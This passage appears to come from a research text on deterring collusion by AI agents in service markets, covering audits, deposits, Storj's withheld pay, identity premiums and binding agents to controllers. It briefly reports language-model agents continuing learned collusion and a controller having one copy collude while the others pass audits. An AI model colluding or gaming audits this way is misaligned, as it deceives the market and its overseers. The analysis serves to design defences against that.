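Many firms run several agents under one credential, usually for convenience. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations used shared keys for their agents and only 21.9% treated agents as separate identities. In a service market, agents that share a credential automatically share any penalty. But it is harder to tell which agent did a job, so the controller may not know which one to repair. One stolen key can also ruin the whole group's reputation. Anduin similarly cannot separate the payment histories of agents that share a wallet.

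These problems are easier to handle if each instance has its own credential and all instances share one public record. The auditor can then trace a bad job to a particular instance, and the penalty still reaches the controller. However, software alone cannot prove that a credential belongs to only one running copy. Otsuka and colleagues note that such proof requires tying the credential to specific hardware.

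### What an audit of one copy tells about the others

How much an auditor learns from auditing one copy depends on whether the controller gives all copies the same instructions. Suppose there are ten copies and the auditor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the controller is colluding.

If a colluding controller would make all ten copies collude on every job, one clean audit lowers the probability that the controller is colluding from 20% to about 5%, and a second lowers it to 1%, whichever copies the auditor chooses. If the controller would make only one copy collude, a clean audit of a randomly chosen copy lowers the probability only to about 19%. A controller that knows this can keep nine copies honest and use the tenth to collude, so the auditor should not check the tenth less often because the other nine passed their audits.

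An auditor learns more from catching one copy colluding than from a clean audit. Either the controller is willing to collude or it has failed to control its agent, so the auditor has reason to check the other copies immediately. If the controller runs ten copies and all of them collude on every job, checking one job from each of the other nine will almost certainly expose at least one more. If those nine audits are clean, probably only the first copy was colluding, although the controller may have planned it that way.

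Copies of a language model can also behave differently without any such plan. In *Sticky Collusion*, agents with a history of collusion often continued it, while fresh copies of the same model started out following the rule. An audit is therefore most informative about copies that share the audited agent's memory and working partners as well as its model. A fresh copy may be honest at first and then learn to collude from the same partner, so clean early audits are weak evidence of how it will behave later.

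## Penalties that survive a change of identity

A controller with a mature spare identity loses only about 2.7 when an audit exposes its agent, but deterring collusion in the running example requires a loss of 25. A market can close this gap by holding money or future income that the controller cannot carry over to its next identity, or by making new identities traceable to the same controller.

### Deposits

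Slashing is the forfeiture of an agent's deposit after proven misconduct. Because the market already holds the money, the controller cannot avoid the loss by abandoning the identity. In the example, a deposit of about 22 raises L to 25 and restores deterrence. Each identity needs its own deposit, so a controller running ten identities has to lock up ten deposits.

Deposits also cost honest agents money, because they could otherwise lend or trade the digital dollars they lock up, as Gatta and colleagues point out. If locking up money costs 0.5% per period, a deposit of 22 costs an honest agent 0.11 per period, or 11% of its profit. At 2% per period, the rate implied by the discount factor of 0.98, the deposit costs 44% of its profit.

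A deposit can still cost honest newcomers less than probation. Suppose the market replaces probation with a deposit of 24. If tying up that money costs 0.5% per period, entering the market is worth about 42 to an honest newcomer, compared with less than 24 under a probation of 34 periods. At 2%, the deposit is hardly better than probation. The deposit also keeps out newcomers that would earn the money back but don't have it yet.

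The market has to hold an agent's deposit until it has audited the agent's last jobs, so that the deposit is still there if an audit finds collusion. If audits are slow, an agent can also risk the same deposit on many jobs at once. Suppose results arrive only after every tenth job. An agent that colludes on all ten gains 20 and has a 57% chance of at least one finding. With 25 to lose, its expected loss is only 14. The loss would have to be about 35 to deter it, and about 200 if the agent can finish a hundred jobs before the first result. The market therefore has to audit quickly, limit the number of unaudited jobs, or require a larger deposit as their number grows.

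#### Wrongful forfeiture and who decides

If 5% of audits of honest work raise a false alarm and the auditor checks 10% of jobs, an honest agent loses its deposit once in 200 jobs on average, which costs it another 11% of its profit. Requiring two independent auditors to agree would reduce wrongful forfeitures to one in 4,000 jobs. But if each auditor exposes 80% of collusion, both expose only 64% of it, so the deposit has to rise to about 29. A wrongful forfeiture is easier to reverse than a reputation penalty, because the market can return the money after a successful appeal, but lost customers may not come back.

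A program can decide on a forfeiture if it can check the misconduct itself, as with a missing file. A bad translation or a secret referral fee requires judgement, and whoever judges has power over every agent's deposit. It also matters who gets the money:

- If the auditor keeps it, the auditor profits from false findings.
- If customers receive it, they have a reason to complain about good work.
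- If half of it goes to whoever reports the misconduct, a controller that expects exposure can report itself from another account and recover half, so the deposit has to be twice as large.

Destroying the money avoids all of this but compensates nobody.

### Withheld earnings at Storj

A market can also build up a deposit from an agent's early pay. One example is Storj, a network that pays strangers to store customers' files on their spare disk space. Their computers are called storage nodes, and servers called Satellites choose, audit, score and pay them. Anyone can run a Satellite, but according to the white paper, many customers will probably use one run by a trusted party, such as Storj Labs.

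#### How the audits work

Storj encodes each segment of a file as many pieces, only a fraction of which are needed to rebuild the segment. *Reputation matters when it comes to storage nodes*, an older Storj company post, describes storing 80 pieces, any 29 of which are enough. For an audit, the Satellite picks a small slice of a segment and asks every node that holds a piece for its part of that slice. Because the parts are redundant, an error-correcting algorithm can identify wrong ones, up to 25 when there are 80 pieces and 29 are needed. This means the Satellite doesn't need its own copy of the file.

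An earlier version of Storj prepared its audit questions when a customer uploaded a file. A node could learn the questions, keep only the answers, and delete the rest of the file. The current version can ask about any slice of a file, and the white paper requires every stored byte to have the same chance of an audit. If a node responds to the Satellite that audits it but does not send the data, the Satellite keeps repeating the same audit, so the node can't avoid failing by withholding its answer when it has lost a file.

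#### From audits to a score

The score adapts a statistical method called the Beta reputation system, as Storj's *Reputation scoring* explains. The Satellite keeps two numbers for each node, α for passed audits and β for failed ones. After each audit, it multiplies both by 0.999 and adds 1 to α for a pass or to β for a failure. The score is

score = α / (α + β)

According to the plan in *Tuning audit scoring*, a thread on Storj's forum, a new node starts with α = 1,000 and β = 0, and the Satellite disqualifies it if its audit score falls below 0.96. If a node with a perfect record then fails n audits in a row, its score becomes 0.999^n, which drops below 0.96 at the 41st failure. Over time, the score settles near the share of audits the node passes, with most of the weight on the last thousand or so.

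Under the previous rule, ten failures in a row were enough to disqualify a node, and the threshold was 60%. *New audit scoring is live*, another forum thread, explains that scores fluctuated so much that some nodes with serious data loss survived. The new rule is supposed to spare nodes that have lost up to 2% of their data and remove those that have lost 4% or more, while survival between those levels depends partly on luck. A node could therefore deliberately delete 2% of its files and probably stay in the network, but this tolerance protects honest operators whose disks have minor faults.

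Some operators worried about wrongful disqualification. One calculated that a busy node could go through 40 audits in about ten minutes, so a loose cable could get it disqualified before the owner noticed. Another replied that the software has other safeguards against such faults. The penalty for being offline is milder. According to Storj's *Why is my node disqualified?*, a node can be offline for 288 hours before it is suspended. The white paper's design has no process for contesting a score.

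#### What a disqualified operator loses

Disqualification permanently invalidates the node's identity, and the Satellite moves its data to other nodes. The operator can return only by starting from scratch, as a forum reply in *Disqualified after 3 years* tells one operator. The operator has to create a new identity by trying keys until one meets a mathematical condition, which takes computing time. The new node then goes through vetting, during which Satellites give it little data, and only extra copies that no file depends on. Vetting lasts at least one payment period. The node is paid for what it stores during this time, so its income is reduced but not zero.

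The operator can also lose the pay that Storj has held back. Storj's *How does held back amount work?*, an undated help page, gives this schedule:

| Month of operation | What happens to the node's pay |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Storj withholds 75% |
| 4–6 | Storj withholds 50% |
| 7–9 | Storj withholds 25% |
| 10–15 | Storj pays everything |
| 16 | Storj also returns half of the withheld total |

The operator gets the other half if the node hands over its files before it leaves. If it leaves abruptly, Storj keeps the money to pay for rebuilding the lost pieces. A node with constant revenue would have 4.5 months' revenue at risk from month 9 to month 15, and 2.25 months' afterwards. A node's revenue usually grows as its disk fills, but the withheld amount stops growing after month 9, so the penalty shrinks relative to what the node earns, unlike a stake that rises with the volume of business.

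The effect on behavior may be even smaller. In *Thoughts on held back amount*, one operator argues that anyone who plans to run a node until its disk fails should write off the withheld money. If operators think this way, disqualification takes away no money they expected to receive, so the withheld amount is not part of L.

Evidence on how often operators leave and come back is anecdotal. In *New node*, an operator whose disk had failed tried to return with a new identity at an internet address where three of their other nodes were running normally. Although the operator wasn't cheating, the case shows that one operator can run several nodes and replace one. *Reputation and Node Selection*, a Storj design note, lists a node's internet address as a factor in choosing nodes, which could limit the benefit of running many in one place.

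#### Why withheld pay is weaker than a deposit

Withholding pay means newcomers don't need money in advance, but a new agent has little to lose. Suppose the market in the running example withholds an agent's whole profit of 1 per job until it holds 22. A controller with spare identities colludes from the first job and receives the gain of 2 per job as a side payment, which the market cannot withhold. On average, an audit exposes the agent after 12.5 jobs. By then, collusion has earned the controller 25, and it forfeits only about 10.5 in withheld profit. Even after paying for a replacement identity, the controller earns about 1.9 per job, compared with 1 for an honest agent. If the market instead required a deposit of 22 in advance, collusion would earn no more than honesty.

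Withheld pay thus protects a market best against agents that have been honest for some time. For new agents, the market also needs a small deposit, more frequent audits, or jobs where agents gain little from collusion.

### Higher prices for long-lived identities

Controllers also have a reason to keep an old identity if it earns more per job than a new one. In *Using Identity Premium for Honesty Enforcement and Whitewashing Prevention*, Vu, Zhang and Aberer propose a price that rises with the number of transactions completed under the same identity.

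As in Vu and Aberer's earlier model, the client first uses a detection program and a blacklist to exclude suspected cheats. The remaining providers bid for the job without revealing their identities, and the lowest bid wins. The client then pays a winning newcomer less than it bid, and pays a long-serving provider a premium.

To see how large the premium has to be, let c be the share of the price that a provider gains by cheating. Let D be the amount by which cheating raises its chance of going on the blacklist. Cheating on a job with price P gains c × P. If the provider then has to change identity, it loses the premium on its next job. When new identities are free, cheating does not pay if

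premium on the next job ≥ (c / D) × P

Suppose the program is wrong 10% of the time and the blacklist requires three findings. Cheating then raises the risk of blacklisting by D = 0.9³ − 0.1³ = 0.728. If cheating gains half the price, c / D is 0.5 / 0.728 = 0.69. With a standard price of 100, a newcomer would receive 31 for its first job, 53 for its second, 68 for its third and 98 for its tenth. Over its career, an honest provider gives up about 2.2 times the standard price of one job.

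#### When the premium works

Vu and colleagues prove that such a premium keeps a rational provider honest in every transaction except its last, as long as the program's error rate is below 50%. But the price stays bounded only if c / D is less than 1. Otherwise, each premium must be at least the full price of the previous job. If a seller can keep the entire payment and deliver nothing, c is 1 and the price grows without limit. With the same detection program and a first price of 50, the 21st job would cost more than 1,000 times the standard price. Vu and colleagues conclude that a market like eBay, where new identities are easy to create, could use the scheme only if each provider sells few items.

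Sampled audits make the condition much harder to meet. In the running example, collusion raises the chance of exposure by only 0.08, so the gain from collusion must be less than 8% of the price. With a gain of 2, a job would have to cost more than 25. The condition is this strict partly because the formula counts only the premium on the next job. An agent that expects many more jobs would lose part of the premium on each of them until its new identity earned the full premium, so a smaller premium might be enough.

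Vu and colleagues cite a study in which eBay buyers paid about 8% more to reputable sellers. By the formula above, a premium of that size would deter a seller only if cheating gained it at most about 5% of the price. Clients also have a reason to avoid the premium, because a newcomer at 31 is a bargain if nearly all providers are honest. In an open market, nobody can stop a client from hiring one directly.

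A controller could also raise a spare identity's transaction count by buying from itself. Vu and colleagues rely on the detection program to recognise the ratings from such sales. If it misses them, the premium rewards fake sales.

### Identities that lead back to a controller

Deposits and premiums make it expensive to replace an identity. A market can instead prevent replacement. Friedman and Resnick, who showed that easily replaced pseudonyms force newcomers to accept worse treatment until they build a reputation, also describe a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once per market. A trusted intermediary checks who the person is and signs one pseudonym with a blind signature, a cryptographic method that lets it sign the pseudonym without seeing it. The person stays anonymous, even to the intermediary, but cannot return to the market under another name.

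If this works, the controller in the running example again loses 49 when it is exposed. Probation is then unnecessary, and a suspension of 36 periods is enough to deter collusion. The identifier must belong to the controller and cover all its agents, because one identifier per agent would again allow any number of copies.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose identity binding, which connects an agent to a person or company that the law can reach. It involves authenticating the person or company and linking that identity to a particular agent or its actions. They compare it to car registration, which links a license plate to a driver. Such a link could add legal damages to the penalty of lost business. An agent can also be linked to more than one party, since an employee, a manager and their company may share responsibility for what it does.

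The technology for binding agents to their owners' identities is incomplete. Banks already verify their customers, but Chan and colleagues note that nothing comparable exists for dealings between agents. An agent's messages could include its owner's identity, but somebody could remove it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the infrastructure still missing. It distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents from several organisations with agreed rules, and open environments without a central authority. Organisations with agreed rules can make identity binding a condition of entry. In an open environment, somebody first has to persuade requesters to refuse agents without it.

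Linking an agent to a principal also helps only if the principal's own identity is hard to replace. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose identifying an agent by its code, its behavior, its cryptographic keys and the human who delegated authority to it. They assume that attackers can register new identifiers and copy models at almost no cost, so only the link to a human can connect a controller to its past conduct. But their system accepts existing human identifiers, including some that people create for themselves. If the human can replace that identifier as easily as the agent's, the link adds nothing to L.

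#### Privacy and exclusion

Identity binding could reveal who buys what from whom, which could expose a company's plans or a patient's illness. Chan and colleagues reply that an identity can be linked to an agent without being made public. A trusted intermediary could disclose the identity only for legal action, or confirm only that a real person is responsible. However, the intermediary would then hold valuable records that it could leak or misuse.

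Friedman and Resnick's pseudonyms protect privacy better, but they weaken penalties. If the intermediary cannot connect a pseudonym to a person, no court can make that person pay damages. A person who uses a different pseudonym in each market can also continue in the others after being excluded from one.

Some honest people will lack the documents to get a credential or live in a country where no accepted issuer operates. A market could let them pay a deposit instead. Permanent identifiers also make mistakes more serious, since an agent wrongly found guilty cannot start again. This is a reason to allow appeals and to use the 36-period suspension rather than a lifetime ban.

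#### Stolen and rented credentials

A thief who misuses somebody else's credential keeps the gain, but the penalty falls on the victim. Better key management reduces this risk. In Storj, each node has a master key, which the operator should keep offline, and a working key for daily use. If somebody steals the working key, the operator can replace it without losing the node's identity. The same design would work for a person's credential.

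Renting is harder to prevent because the owner cooperates. A rented credential gives the controller another replacement identity. Together with the 2.7 for a spare, the rent would have to be at least 22 to deter collusion. People who never plan to use the market would probably accept much less, since they would lose nothing if banned. Making the owner liable for the agent's misconduct would raise the rent, if the market can collect from the owner.

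Binding does not have to be perfect, though. Let b be the probability that the market recognises an excluded controller when it returns. The controller loses 49 if it does and 2.7 if it does not, so deterrence requires

b × 49 + (1 − b) × 2.7 ≥ 25

or a b of at least 48%. This holds only if controllers cannot tell in advance whether the market will recognise them. One that has a reliable supply of stolen credentials knows that its own b is close to zero.

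#### Enforcement across borders

A market can exclude a controller without going to court. A verified name is of little use for collecting damages if the controller is a shell company in a country whose courts will not help. Even where the courts do help, a one-cent job is not worth a lawsuit.

If the controller can found a new company for each return, its loss is the cost of founding one. Suppose that is $100. If an honest job earns a profit of one cent, the 25 units needed for deterrence are worth 25 cents, so a $100 loss is more than enough. If a job earns $1,000, the same 25 units are worth $25,000, and the controller will pay for a new company. Verifying companies may therefore be enough for small jobs, while large jobs require identifying the people behind the companies or taking a deposit.

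### What each tool requires

The tools differ in what a market needs in order to use them.

| Tool | Proof of misconduct | Capital | Link to a controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Needed before the agent can withdraw the money | About 22 in advance | Not needed |
| Withheld earnings | Needed before the market pays out | None in advance, but pay arrives late | Not needed |
| Premium for long service | Needed often, unless cheating gains little relative to the price | Enough to survive low early prices | Not needed |
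| Binding or unreplaceable pseudonym | Can come later, if the controller is still in reach | None | Has to work in about half of all returns |

None of these penalties replaces audits, and they differ in how well they deter collusion when audits are rare. If the auditor checks only 1% of jobs, deterring collusion requires a loss of 250. A deposit of about 247 would be enough, for agents that can afford one. Exclusion costs a controller with one agent at most 49, so identity binding would be enough only if the market could also recover damages or if the controller had several agents to lose.

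A market can combine a weak link between an agent's old and new identities with a smaller deposit. If it recognises a returning controller a quarter of the time, the expected loss from exposure without a deposit is about 14, and a deposit of 11 covers the rest. Agents that want to stay anonymous could pay the full 22. The market should not waive the deposit entirely for agents with a verified owner, because controllers would then use stolen or rented credentials to avoid it.
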